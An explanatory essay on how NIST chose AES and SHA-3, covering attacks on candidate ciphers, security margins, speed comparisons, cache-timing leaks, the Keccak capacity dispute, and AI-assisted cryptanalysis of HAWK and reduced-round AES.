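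These rewards attract people from a small pool. Bernstein points out that a contest may draw analysts away from other work but also creates dozens of designs that would not otherwise exist, so each design may get no more scrutiny than it would without a contest. Cutting the field helps, but even the AES finalists had only nine months before the deadline for final comments. In a passage Bernstein quotes, NESSIE, a European project that evaluated ciphers at the time, complained that the effort spent on the five finalists' security had been "very limited" and cited for comparison the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. The shortage has lasted, and in December 2025, more than a year into the second round of the additional signature contest, Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, was still encouraging the community to attack the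 candidates.

Bernstein also argues that academic cryptographers, as a group, benefit when designs keep failing. Their employers pay them to publish, and each failure gives them reason to write papers on the attack and on possible replacements, while users bear the damage. If a contest required every cipher to have twice as many rounds as it seemed to need, he says, most breaks would disappear and papers would be harder to publish. The community therefore has a reason to call such margins wasteful.

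Parts of the record fit this account. NIST credited Serpent with a high security margin and Rijndael with an adequate one, and chose the faster Rijndael. The eSTREAM committee selected Bernstein's own cipher, Salsa20, with 12 rounds, although he had recommended 20. But pressure for speed also comes from people who don't depend on publishing papers. In 1976 representatives of Motorola and Collins Radio opposed a longer DES key because they thought it would be hard to fit on a chip. An individual designer's incentive also differs from the group's, because a designer whose cipher is broken during a contest loses the contest, and somebody else usually publishes the attack.

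Bernstein himself reports that nothing had publicly gone wrong with any of the six CAESAR winners in the 59 months after their selection, though he warns that some attacks take longer to find. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that contests tempt designers to trim their security margins and give analysts little reason to spend a year on an obscure candidate that is unlikely to win. Designers are tempted because a slow cipher may lose and a large margin earns little credit.

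### Attacks found with AI

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, then a candidate in the additional signature contest. HAWK had passed two rounds of review, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) had announced its advance to the third round that May. In a passage quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, however, NIST had named a fuller understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge for the scheme.

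Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a particular kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would open the way to an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could do so. The model found a usable symmetry, which roughly halves the effective key size. For the small HAWK-256 version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK would lose much of what made it attractive. Anthropic sent the attack to the designers in June. Leiden University, one of the institutions behind HAWK, acknowledged the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and the team has withdrawn the scheme.

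The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Its supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Another Anthropic researcher used the same model to speed up the best attack of its type on 7-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The researcher gave the model only three substantive prompts over the three days that led to the main idea. If other groups can repeat this, the supply of attackers will depend less on a few dozen specialists.

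The supply of people who can check an attack has not grown as much. The HAWK attack can be run in full, so a computer can confirm that it recovers keys. Nobody can run the AES attack, because it still needs more chosen messages than anyone could collect. The model developed it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. AI therefore relieves the shortage of experts most when an attack can be demonstrated. When the claim rests on an estimate, as with Kyber-512, AI may give the same few experts more to check.

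Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its model's successes. Its account describes several smaller gains, including some against Salsa20 and the hash function SHA-1, but does not list the designs the model made no progress against. A cipher missing from the account may have resisted a long attack or may never have been a target.

Designers can use the same tools. The talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how its author and three doctoral students used AI models to write software for three new schemes intended for another NIST process. The partly automated work took one to two weeks per scheme, whereas such coding used to take months. A future contest may therefore receive more candidates as well as more attacks.

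## How was the Advanced Encryption Standard chosen?

NIST announced the AES contest in January 1997 and issued the finished standard, FIPS 197, in November 2001. It received 21 ciphers and accepted 15, from companies and universities in twelve countries. Within a year, analysts had found serious flaws in five of them. NIST named five finalists in August 1999 and chose Rijndael in October 2000, although it credited three of the other finalists with a larger security margin.

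### The ciphers that fell early

*Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on DEAL, FROG, HPC, LOKI97 and Magenta. Cryptographers at the first candidate conference, in August 1998, broke Deutsche Telekom's Magenta almost immediately after hearing its designers describe it. Biham, Alex Biryukov and Niels Ferguson were among those who wrote up the attack.

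Magenta's weakness was in how it used its key. The cipher splits a 128-bit key into two halves, A and B, and uses them in the order A, A, B, B, A, A over its six rounds. An attacker who guesses A can compute the first two rounds forwards and the last two backwards, leaving only the middle two. Those rounds apply the same function with the same half-key, so they must produce the same output whenever they receive the same input. Among 2^33 known messages, a few such repeated inputs should occur, and a wrong guess at A will fail to give matching outputs for them. Trying all 2^64 values of A on 2^33 messages takes 2^97 steps. That is too many for anyone to carry out, but about two billion times fewer than the 2^128 steps of a brute-force search. NIST verified the attack.

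The Hasty Pudding Cipher (HPC) had a different fault. For one 128-bit key in 256, about 2^30 other keys encrypt every message identically, which NIST confirmed with its own statistical tests. An attacker who could list one key from each group of equivalent keys would need to try only about 2^90 keys to cover all 2^120 affected ones. The attack would work against only one user in 256, and dividing 2^90 by that probability gives a workload of about 2^98, close to the figure for Magenta.

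The other three failures varied in severity. LOKI97 could be broken with about 2^56 messages. Roughly one in a billion FROG keys was weak enough for an attacker to recover with about 2^56 work. DEAL was no stronger with a 192-bit key than with a 128-bit one.

A cipher's design history was a poor guide to whether it would withstand attack. LOKI97 was broken even though it came from a family of ciphers dating back to 1989, and three of the five broken candidates used the same basic structure as DES. All five were among the slowest entries, so NIST would probably have dropped them even if nobody had attacked them. The first round showed that public attacks find flaws quickly, but those attacks may not have changed the list of finalists much.

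One candidate, DFC, came with a proof that one of its components made the cipher secure against certain types of attack, under a particular mathematical model. Other researchers then attacked a version with 6 of the 8 rounds, using a method the model didn't cover. DFC's designers maintained that the proof still added value, but conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". NIST dropped DFC, partly for its low security margin and partly because it ran well only on 64-bit processors.

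NIST eliminated four more unbroken ciphers because similar entries were better. It preferred Serpent to CAST-256 and SAFER+, which were also slow and conservatively designed, and preferred Rijndael and Twofish to CRYPTON and E2. CRYPTON's designer had tried to fix a minor weakness in how the cipher derived its round keys, but the new version also changed the S-boxes, and NIST rejected it as too large a change. NIST also viewed any candidate that needed a security fix less favourably, since one flaw might indicate others.

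### Five finalists and their margins

The second round of the contest ran until May 2000 and drew 37 conference papers and 136 sets of comments. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) records no attack on the full version of any finalist, so NIST had to compare the ciphers by the attacks on versions with fewer rounds of encryption.

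| Finalist | Designers | Full cipher rounds | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 16 core rounds and 16 simpler mixing rounds | 11 core rounds without the mixing, 5 with it | High |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | 10, 12 or 14, depending on key length | 7 of 10, 7 of 12, 9 of 14 | Adequate |
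| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 32 | 9 | High |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and colleagues | 16 | 6 | High |

Most attacks on Rijndael extended one that its designers, Daemen and Rijmen, had published themselves. It is named after Square, the earlier cipher on which Rijndael is based. The attacker obtains encryptions of 256 messages that are identical except in one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values. After three rounds, the 256 results add up to zero in every byte position (in binary addition without carrying). To attack four rounds, the attacker guesses a byte of the last round key, uses it to undo part of the last round, and checks whether the resulting bytes add up to zero. A wrong guess passes about once in 256 times, so repeating the test a few times leaves the right one. Each further round makes the attacker guess more of the key at once. Daemen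 and Rijmen reached six rounds this way. The attack on seven rounds of the 128-bit version needed nearly all of the 2^128 possible messages.

NIST did not want to turn such results into a score. Rijndael was descended from a cipher with a published attack, which gave analysts a starting point. An unfamiliar design might look strong because few people knew how to attack it. There was little evidence for Twofish's high margin, since NIST knew of no attacks, other than the designers' own, on versions of Twofish simplified only by removing rounds. A round also does more work in some ciphers than in others. Nechvatal and colleagues conclude that judging the security of unbroken ciphers is "largely guesswork".

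Several commenters wanted NIST to add rounds to the ciphers with smaller margins. One suggestion was to require twice as many rounds as anyone had attacked, which would have given the 128-bit version of Rijndael 12 to 14 rounds instead of 10. NIST declined because the commenters disagreed about which ciphers to change and by how much, some designs did not specify how to produce keys for extra rounds, and Rijndael's designers said their margin was sufficient.

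### Why the speed figures disagreed

Speed mattered more in the final choice because no finalist had been broken, but speed measurements varied widely. The table gives the cycles needed to encrypt one 16-byte block on a Pentium, along with each figure scaled to the number of rounds Biham proposed as the safe minimum.

| Version | Biham's measurements | Later, faster programs |
|---|---|---|
| Rijndael, all 10 rounds | 1,276 | 320 |
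| Serpent, all 32 rounds | 1,800 | 800 |
| Rijndael, 8 rounds | 1,021 | 256 |
| Serpent, 17 rounds | 956 | 425 |

Biham compiled C programs with a standard compiler, while Schneier's team timed Rijndael in assembly language, in which a programmer chooses each processor instruction. The team estimated 1,100 cycles for Serpent, and a programmer named Osvik then reduced that to 800.

Rijndael gained so much because a good programmer can merge most of its steps. Each round replaces every byte using the S-box, moves the bytes around and mixes them in groups of four. A straightforward program does these steps one after another, but a faster one precomputes their combined effect and stores it in tables, so that a round takes little more than 16 table lookups and some additions. The full cipher then needs about 160 lookups, and a Pentium could execute two instructions per cycle, so Bernstein sees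 no good reason for the cipher to take 1,276 cycles.

Serpent needs a different technique. Each of its rounds applies the same small S-box to 32 groups of four bits. Looking up each group separately wastes most of a 32-bit processor's capacity. In the bitslice method, the program puts the first bit of every group into one 32-bit word, the second bits into another, and so on. It then computes the S-box with logical operations on whole words, which handles all 32 groups at once. The speed depends on finding a short sequence of operations that gives the right output. Computers can search for one, and one such search took 1,000 hours of computing.

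NIST left the results of these searches out of its speed tables. Nechvatal and colleagues argue that a paper optimising a single cipher is a poor basis for comparison, because nobody knows how fast the others would become with equal effort. They also doubted that ordinary developers would do that much work. Bernstein finds this unpersuasive, since a few dozen computers can do 1,000 hours of searching in a day and everyone who uses the cipher benefits. He is right that the searching is practical. NIST's worry about unequal effort was more reasonable than its doubt about developers, though it could have published the figures with a warning.

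Whether better code favoured Serpent or Rijndael depends on the measure. The gap between the full ciphers narrowed slightly, from 524 cycles to 480, but Serpent went from taking 1.4 times as long as Rijndael to 2.5 times. With Biham's minimum numbers of rounds, Serpent was slightly faster at first and clearly slower later. But Bernstein now considers 12 rounds enough for Serpent, and at 12 rounds the faster program would take about 300 cycles, close to the 256 that Rijndael takes with Biham's minimum.

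### Rijndael or Serpent?

NIST decided early in its deliberations to choose only one cipher. At the third candidate conference, in April 2000, most of the audience had supported this by a show of hands. Manufacturers expected customers to demand any second or backup cipher too, and adding it to their products would raise manufacturers' costs and expose them to more patent claims.

The selection team agreed that Rijndael would provide good security for the foreseeable future and was efficient and flexible enough for many kinds of equipment. In software tests, Rijndael was consistently among the fastest finalists, while Serpent was consistently among the slowest at encrypting and decrypting. On the Motorola 6805, a very small processor, Rijndael was at least twice as fast as any other finalist. When another study added protection against attackers who measure a smart card's power use, Rijndael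 was nearly three times as fast as the next fastest cipher.

Serpent and Rijndael were much closer in speed in purpose-built hardware than in software. Serpent usually had the highest throughput when a chip could work on many blocks at once, and Rijndael usually did when each block had to wait for the previous one. Hardware needs circuits for Rijndael's large tables, whereas software can read them with memory instructions the processor already has.

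Bernstein objects that NIST called security the most important factor but rejected Serpent when its only complaints were about the cipher's performance. He also argues that the contest compared the wrong versions. By his count, 12 rounds of Serpent offer the same security as 8 rounds of Rijndael for about half the work, using about 75 elementary bit operations per bit of data instead of 160. But Serpent's designers had asked for 32 rounds, and NIST judged it as submitted. Bernstein asks whether such a contest measures the quality of a design or the designer's luck in choosing the number of rounds.

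NIST considered comparing ciphers at their minimum safe number of rounds but rejected the idea. Nechvatal and colleagues explain in the first-round report that such comparisons deal with hypothetical ciphers and that some of the minimums were guesses. NIST was willing to accept many balances between speed and security, provided that a cipher had some security margin.

NIST's choice of Rijndael was defensible, because putting security first does not determine how much speed to give up for extra security margin when every finalist seems secure. NIST's refusal to adjust the number of rounds is harder to defend. Rijndael with 14 rounds would take about 40% longer than with 10, or roughly 450 cycles with the faster program, which is still well below Serpent's 800. That version would have had twice as many rounds as known attacks could then break and kept most of Rijndael's speed, though it would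 have needed further study.

### The leak that the review missed

In both of its reports, NIST wrongly stated that table lookups are "not vulnerable to timing attacks", which are side-channel attacks that measure how long a computer takes. NIST took this classification from a study by Daemen and Rijmen, who had entered Rijndael in the competition. They ranked Rijndael and Serpent among the easiest ciphers to protect, and MARS and RC6 among the hardest. NIST warned that any particular program might still be vulnerable, but the error about lookups remained through two rounds of review, even though rival teams had good reason to challenge it.

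The mistake was to assume that every table lookup takes the same time. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching anything else from main memory takes many times longer. The cache stores data in blocks, often 64 bytes long, and a block of that size holds 16 of the four-byte entries in Rijndael's large tables. The time a lookup takes can therefore reveal which block the program used.

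In the first round, the program combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key and looks up the result in a table. An attacker who knows the message and discovers which of the table's 16 blocks the program read learns four of the result's eight bits, and hence four bits of the key byte. Repeating this for all 16 bytes gives 64 bits of a 128-bit key, and lookups in the second round can supply the rest. An attacker with a program on the same machine can fill the cache with his own data, wait for an encryption, and then time how long his data takes to read to find out which parts the processor evicted. Other attackers average the total encryption time over many messages.

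More rounds would not have helped, because the attacker observes the cipher's first steps directly and does not have to work backwards through the rest. Those steps are the same whether 10 or 100 rounds follow. Bernstein, who published one of the early attacks of this kind in 2005, argues more generally that security margins protect against better mathematical attacks but not against every way a cipher can fail.

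The leak also casts doubt on the speed comparison. Rijndael's fastest programs on ordinary processors got their speed from looking up values in large tables, at addresses that depended on the key. Bitslice Serpent avoids this leak by using logical operations instead of those lookups. Rijndael would have compared less favourably in software if NIST had considered only programs without the leak, but nobody at NIST knew to do so.

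### How AES has held up

Daemen and Rijmen's cipher has resisted purely mathematical attack well. Mouha (2021), in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, collected the main results for NIST after twenty years. The fastest attack he lists on full AES-128 takes about 2^125.9 encryptions, about a quarter of the 2^128 needed to try every key. The attack still tries every key, but it repeats only part of the cipher for most of them. It also needs 2^72 messages encrypted under the unknown key, so it is not a practical threat.

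Attacks on shortened versions of AES have advanced slowly. The best attack on AES-128 covered seven rounds in both 2000 and 2021, although by 2021 it needed far less computation, about 2^99 encryptions. The attack that Anthropic's model found in 2026 also covers no more than seven rounds. For the two longer key lengths, single-key attacks now cover about two more rounds than they did in 2000.

The results are worse when an attacker can see messages encrypted under several unknown keys that differ in a way he knows or chooses. In that case, Mouha lists an attack on the full 14 rounds of AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 encryptions, far below the intended 2^256. An application that picks its keys independently and at random gives an attacker no such relationship. Still, the margin against this type of attack has gone from five rounds in 2000 to none. During the contest, some reviewers had worried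 about how Rijndael derives its round keys, because someone who learns certain bits can calculate others. Another commenter feared that the simple algebraic structure of the S-box would let attackers solve the cipher as a system of equations, but none of the significant attacks in Mouha's list works that way.

Most users now have hardware that avoids the timing leak, because nearly all modern 64-bit processors have instructions that perform an AES round directly, without tables in memory. AES can be slow on devices without these instructions. From 2015, Android required phones to encrypt their storage but exempted those on which AES was too slow. Bernstein cites Google's figures for one common processor without the instructions, which decrypted 20 megabytes a second with AES and 112 with Adiantum, a scheme based on his own cipher ChaCha. Google began using Adiantum on such phones in 2019.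 Bernstein also reports that timing attacks on AES were still causing security problems in 2024.

When NIST chose Rijndael, it promised to re-evaluate the standard formally every five years. According to Mouha, NIST had not tried before his review to bring together two decades of research on AES. By then AES protected web connections, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and bank cards, and one study estimated its economic benefit at more than $250 billion. In May 2023 NIST reissued FIPS 197 with editorial changes but the same algorithm. In December 2024 it proposed standardizing a version of Rijndael with 256-bit blocks, which would let users safely encrypt more data under one key. Daemen and Rijmen had included that option in their original submission, but NIST had asked only for 128-bit blocks.

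## How was SHA-3 chosen?

NIST held the AES contest because its old cipher's key had become too short. It held the SHA-3 contest because cryptographers had found much better attacks on the hash functions that most software used.

### Collisions in MD5 and SHA-1

Attackers look for collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same fingerprint, and for preimages, which are files that match a fingerprint fixed in advance. If the attacker starts from someone else's file and finds a different one with the same fingerprint, that is a second preimage. Collisions take far less work to find, and they are enough to forge signatures because signature software signs a document's fingerprint instead of the whole document. An attacker can prepare two contracts with the same fingerprint, get a signature on the harmless one, and attach that signature to the other.

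Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. Its fingerprints have 128 bits, so a blind search finds a collision (two inputs with the same fingerprint) after about 2^64 attempts. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's inner component, but under conditions that don't arise in normal use, and most software went on using MD5. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented actual MD5 collisions. The following February, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on SHA-1, the US government's standard since 1995. The attack needed about 2^69 operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 needed for a blind search. *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012) gives this attack as the main reason for the contest. Nobody produced an actual SHA-1 collision until 2017, when researchers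 at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two PDF files with the same fingerprint.

By then spies had used MD5 collisions. In 2012 security firms discovered Flame, a spying program, on computers in the Middle East. Microsoft still ran a service that signed certificates using MD5. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, one that the service would sign and one that let them sign software in Microsoft's name. They moved the signature from the first to the second, and Windows computers accepted Flame as a genuine update. Researchers had published an attack of this general type in 2007. But when Marc Stevens of CWI analysed the forged certificate, he found an unpublished variant, which meant that people working in secret had a method that the open literature lacked, as they had with DES.

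NIST already had an alternative to SHA-1 in SHA-2, which NSA designed and NIST published in 2001. Nobody had broken SHA-2, but it came from the same design tradition as MD5 and SHA-1, so the next advance in attacks might have worked against it too.

### From 51 candidates to 14

In its draft rules, NIST planned to judge how closely each candidate resembled a random oracle, an ideal function that answers every new input with fresh random bits. Regenscheid, Perlner and colleagues (2009) report in *Status Report on the First Round of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* that cryptographers strongly criticised this criterion as too subjective. The final call listed specific targets instead, although NIST did not intend them as strict requirements. Disputes continued on the contest's mailing list over how to count the memory an attack uses, and the same issue later arose over Kyber-512. At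 the first candidate conference, in Leuven in February 2009, NIST announced that an attack might not disqualify a candidate if it took much more work than a blind collision search.

NIST had received 64 submissions by October 2008 and accepted 51 that December. ECRYPT, a European research network, recorded attacks on the submissions on its public website, *The SHA-3 Zoo*. At first the site's editors simply marked some submissions as broken, nine in one early version. Later they graded each attack from very theoretical to practical and left the verdict to NIST. By January 2013 they had listed attacks on the main security targets of 27 of the 37 candidates that NIST dropped in the first round.

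One of these was EnRUPT. Sebastiaan Indesteege, who had submitted the rival candidate LANE, and Bart Preneel used differential cryptanalysis to find differences between messages that EnRUPT's mixing was likely to cancel. Their attack took at most about 2^40 steps for any version, and they published an actual collision for the 256-bit version.

An attack on Grøstl was harder to interpret. Like most older hash functions, Grøstl processes a message block by block. Its compression function combines each block with a running value from the blocks before it. Researchers found collisions in a version of this function reduced from 10 rounds to 7, but only if the attacker could choose the running value, which a real attacker can't do freely. NIST took such results seriously because similar ones had preceded the full attacks on older hash functions. It kept Grøstl in the contest, and the designers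 later changed the function to prevent this kind of attack.

NIST was less concerned about JH. A preimage attack on its 512-bit version took slightly fewer than the required 2^512 operations, so JH technically missed a target. Regenscheid and colleagues did not consider the attack a threat, and JH advanced to the final.

On July 24, 2009, NIST cut the number of candidates to 14. It knew of no outside analysis of one of them, Fugue, and hoped that selecting it would attract some. CubeHash, Bernstein's entry, had received a lot of analysis, probably because it was simple and had adjustable settings that let analysts start with weak versions. NIST counted this in its favour. A designer who makes a function easy to attack in small steps may therefore get more evidence of its security, as well as more published attacks.

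### MD6 and the missing proof

Rivest entered MD6, a successor to MD5. ECRYPT's *MD6* lists Yin, who had helped break SHA-1, as a member of his team. The team did not want to rely again on guesses about what future attackers might try, so they aimed to prove that differential attacks, the type that had broken MD5, could not work against MD6.

The proof needed a lot of mixing, which made MD6 slow on ordinary processors. NIST announced that it would keep only candidates that could roughly match SHA-2's speed without giving up security. Eran Tromer, a member of the MD6 team, explained in The Tech's *Rivest, MD5’s Creator, Removes Entry from NIST’s Hash Contest* (2009) that they would have had to cut the mixing to about a third, between 30 and 40 rounds, which was too few for the proof to cover.

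On July 1, 2009, Rivest wrote to NIST's mailing list that MD6 was "not yet ready for the next SHA-3 round". The MD6 team's website denied that this was a withdrawal, as headlines had called it. *MD6 Withdrawn from SHA-3 Competition* (Schneier, 2009) quotes the team as leaving NIST free to select MD6 but suggesting that it might do better to look elsewhere. The team thought every SHA-3 candidate should have a proof of resistance to basic differential attacks, and they did not know how to give one for a faster MD6. NIST did not select MD6, although nobody had broken it, and ECRYPT's list still showed no attack on it in 2013.

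Schneier, whose team had entered the rival function Skein, admired the gesture but thought such proofs overrated, since attackers can use methods that a proof doesn't cover. Finney (2009), in *MD6 withdrawn from SHA-3 competition*, asked how many other candidates would survive Rivest's requirement at a speed that beat SHA-2. Scott Contini, commenting on Schneier's post, defended the requirement. He argued that people had trusted MD5 and SHA-1 mainly because nobody had found a good attack, and both had turned out to be weak. A design with a proof still needs to withstand years of attack, but if it does, it deserves more confidence than one without a proof.

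Contini's argument is sound as far as it goes, since a proof and a record of failed attacks are separate pieces of evidence. But NIST didn't adopt the requirement, and Skein reached the final although, by Schneier's own account, it had no comparable proof. The episode also supports Bernstein's complaint that contests tempt designers to reduce their security margins, since MD6 did not advance after Rivest's team declined to reduce its margin without a proof.

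### How a sponge works

Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche designed Keccak, the eventual winner. Daemen had also co-designed Rijndael. In *Keccak and the SHA-3 Standardization*, Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2013) recall that they began with another design, RadioGatún, but lost confidence in it after their own experiments and outside attacks. With NIST's deadline approaching, they turned to a sponge built around a stronger permutation, a scrambling step that never sends two different inputs to the same output.

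The version for 256-bit fingerprints works as follows:

1. The program sets the 1600 bits of its internal state to zero, pads the message and cuts it into blocks of 1088 bits.
2. It adds the first block to the first 1088 bits of the state, without carrying. It adds nothing to the other 512 bits, which are called the capacity.
3. It scrambles all 1600 bits with a fixed permutation, which uses no key.
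4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every remaining block. Designers call this absorbing.
5. It reads the fingerprint from the first part of the state. If a user wants a longer output, it scrambles the state again and reads more.

The permutation treats the state as a box of 5 × 5 × 64 bits and runs 24 nearly identical rounds. Each round first updates every bit using the sums of two nearby columns. It then shifts bits along the box and rearranges them so that neighbours end up far apart. The next step, the only nonlinear one, flips a bit if the two bits after it in its row are 0 and 1. Finally, the round adds a different constant each time, because otherwise all the rounds would be the same.

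The capacity matters because an attacker can choose the message blocks but can't directly set those 512 bits. If he finds two messages that leave the same values in the capacity, he can choose the next block of each to cancel any difference in the other 1088 bits. The two states are then identical, and they stay identical if he continues both messages the same way. As with any collision, finding a match on *c* bits takes about 2^(*c*/2) attempts, which here is about 2^256.

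The designers proved a more general result for attacks that ignore the permutation's internal details. After *N* uses of the permutation, the attacker's advantage in telling the sponge from a random oracle is at most *N*²/2^(*c*+1), where *c* is the capacity. With a capacity of 512, this bound is 2^−113 after 2^200 uses and reaches one half after 2^256. The proof assumes that the permutation behaves like a random one, which only cryptanalysis can test.

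A larger capacity leaves less room for input, so the function runs more slowly. In the Keccak Team's *News archives 2013* (2013), the designers explain that they made the capacity twice the fingerprint's length to meet NIST's preimage target and avoid disqualification. For 512-bit fingerprints, this meant a capacity of 1024 bits and blocks of only 576, so a long message needs about 1.9 times as many permutations as in the 256-bit version. Bernstein calls the 2^512 preimage target useless and says that it forced SHA-3 to be larger and slower than necessary. NIST had in fact tolerated JH's small shortfall against the same target, but it explained its lenient approach only after the submission deadline. (Its proposal in 2013 to reduce the capacity led to a separate dispute.)

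### Why NIST chose Keccak

After a year of public review, NIST cut the 14 candidates to five in December 2010. It announced Keccak as the winner on October 2, 2012. Chang and colleagues considered all five acceptable and knew of no attack that threatened any of them in practice. The table gives their assessments.

| Finalist | Security margin | Depth of analysis | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE | Very large | Great | Extremely good in software |
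| Grøstl | Among the two smallest | Great | Slow in most software |
| JH | Among the two smallest | Relatively little | Slow in most software |
| Keccak | Very large | Somewhat less than BLAKE, Grøstl and Skein | Close to SHA-2 in software, best in hardware |
| Skein | Between the two groups | Great | Extremely good in software |

NIST would have seriously considered adding rounds to Grøstl or JH before choosing either, though it had declined to add rounds to Rijndael. Keccak's designers had already raised its number of rounds from 18 to 24 at the start of the competition's second round. The best attack that NIST counted worked on five of those 24 rounds and found only a near-collision, which is a pair of inputs whose fingerprints differ in a few bits.

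Keccak's clearest advantage was in hardware, where it processed more data than its rivals for a given area of chip because it moves and combines single bits and needs no circuits for adding long numbers. NIST also valued its difference from SHA-2, which would remain an approved standard. SHA-2, BLAKE and Skein all mix data by adding and rotating whole words, so a future attack on SHA-2 was more likely to work against BLAKE or Skein than against Keccak. Keccak also resists length extension, a known weakness of SHA-2. SHA-256 outputs its entire running value as the fingerprint, so someone who knows the fingerprint and length of a secret message can compute the fingerprint of a longer message that begins with the secret one. Keccak prevents this because a sponge never outputs the part of its running value called the capacity.

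Chang and colleagues admit that Keccak had received "not quite the depth of analysis applied to BLAKE, Grøstl, or Skein". They also note, as NIST had in the AES contest, that a large security margin may partly reflect a lack of attackers. Keccak's designers had held a public contest to attract attackers, who were asked to break shortened versions. Nobody solved a new challenge between March and December 2012, but this is weak evidence unless we know how many people tried.

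NIST wanted a hash function to complement SHA-2, so Keccak's unfamiliar structure was an advantage as well as a risk. BLAKE's security margin was rated as high as Keccak's, and BLAKE had received more analysis, so it would have been the better choice if NIST had wanted the one function most likely to remain unbroken.

### SHA-2 and SHA-3 in use

The SHA-2 failure that NIST had feared did not happen. By 2024 the best published collision attack on SHA-256 covered 31 of its 64 steps. Chang and colleagues had already concluded that no finalist offered "really compelling improvements" over SHA-2, and most users had little reason to switch. SHA-2 remains much more common than SHA-3 and is used in web certificates, software updates and Bitcoin. Many processors now have instructions for SHA-256, which reduce the benefit of Keccak's efficient hardware design.

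SHA-3 is mostly used inside other systems. NIST's post-quantum standards for lattice encryption and signatures use it to generate and compress data, so its use is growing as those standards are adopted. The cryptocurrency Ethereum uses Keccak with the padding from the original submission, which produces different fingerprints from the final standard. Some developers who wanted more speed chose BLAKE2, a descendant of a losing finalist.

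## Did NIST weaken SHA-3 after the contest?

NIST announced Keccak as the winner in October 2012 but did not publish the finished standard until August 2015. In 2013 it planned to make Keccak faster by lowering its capacity, the part of the internal state that input never touches directly. Critics said this would weaken the design, some suspected the NSA, and NIST dropped the plan. The four hash functions in the final standard have the capacities that Keccak's designers submitted, so NIST did not weaken them. The critics had also asked whether an organiser should alter a winning design after the reviewers have finished, which is a separate question from whether a lower capacity would have helped an attacker.

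### The plan to lower the capacity

Keccak's designers had submitted four functions, with fingerprints of 224, 256, 384 and 512 bits, each with a capacity twice the length of its fingerprint. They considered capacities this large wasteful, and suggested lower ones when they visited NIST in February 2013. NIST settled on 256 bits for the two shorter fingerprints and 512 bits for the two longer ones. John Kelsey of NIST presented the plan at a security conference later that month, and he and his colleagues repeated it at other meetings through the spring and summer, but almost nobody commented. In August he described it again at a workshop on cryptographic hardware, where he acknowledged that it was a "pretty big change from the submission" (Kelsey, 2013, *SHA3 Past, Present, and Future*).

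Keccak scrambles a state of 1600 bits, so with a capacity of *c* bits, each call to its permutation absorbs 1600 − *c* bits of the message. The design is meant to resist general attacks up to about 2^(*c*/2) operations. Brute-force search sets a second limit based on the fingerprint's length, *n* bits. The security level is therefore the smaller of *n*/2 and *c*/2 against collisions, and the smaller of *n* and *c*/2 against preimages. The table applies these formulas to the submitted functions and to NIST's plan.

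| Fingerprint (bits) | Capacity | Bits absorbed per call | Increase | Collision security | Preimage security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 448 → 256 | 1152 → 1344 | 17% | 112, unchanged | 224 → 128 |
| 256 | 512 → 256 | 1088 → 1344 | 24% | 128, unchanged | 256 → 128 |
| 384 | 768 → 512 | 832 → 1088 | 31% | 192, unchanged | 384 → 256 |
| 512 | 1024 → 512 | 576 → 1088 | 89% | 256, unchanged | 512 → 256 |

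Only long messages would have gotten the full benefit. A one-megabyte file takes about 7,350 calls with the submitted 256-bit function and would have taken about 5,950 under the plan. For the 512-bit function, the number of calls would have fallen from about 13,900 to about 7,350. A 100-byte message would have gained nothing, because it fits into a single block of the 256-bit function at either capacity.

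Preimages become easier to find at a lower capacity because anyone can run Keccak's permutation backwards. An attacker who wants a file with a particular fingerprint can work from both ends:

1. He feeds 2^(*c*/2) different first blocks into the function and records the state that each one produces.
2. He writes down 2^(*c*/2) final states that begin with the fingerprint he wants, and runs the permutation backwards from each.
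3. He looks for a state from the first list and one from the second that agree in all *c* bits of the capacity. There are 2^*c* pairs, and each agrees with probability 2^−*c*, so he can expect about one match.
4. He chooses a second block that turns the first state of the matching pair into the second. He can do this because the two states differ only in bits that input reaches directly.

For a 256-bit fingerprint, this attack takes about 2^256 operations with a capacity of 512, which is no better than blind search, and about 2^128 with a capacity of 256. Kelsey (2013) explained to a questioner in *please dont weaken pre-image resistance of SHA3* that the fingerprint's length doesn't affect the number of operations. Someone who wanted a 256-bit fingerprint with the traditional 256 bits of preimage security could therefore have used the proposed 512-bit function and discarded half the output.

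### September 2013

About two weeks after Kelsey's August talk, newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the NSA. *What the heck is going on with NIST's cryptographic standard, SHA-3?* (Hall, 2013) summarises their reports that the agency had stolen encryption keys, planted backdoors in products and subverted standard-setting, including NIST's. The press did not say which protocols were affected, but RSA Security soon warned customers about a product that used Dual EC, a random-number generator many people already suspected.

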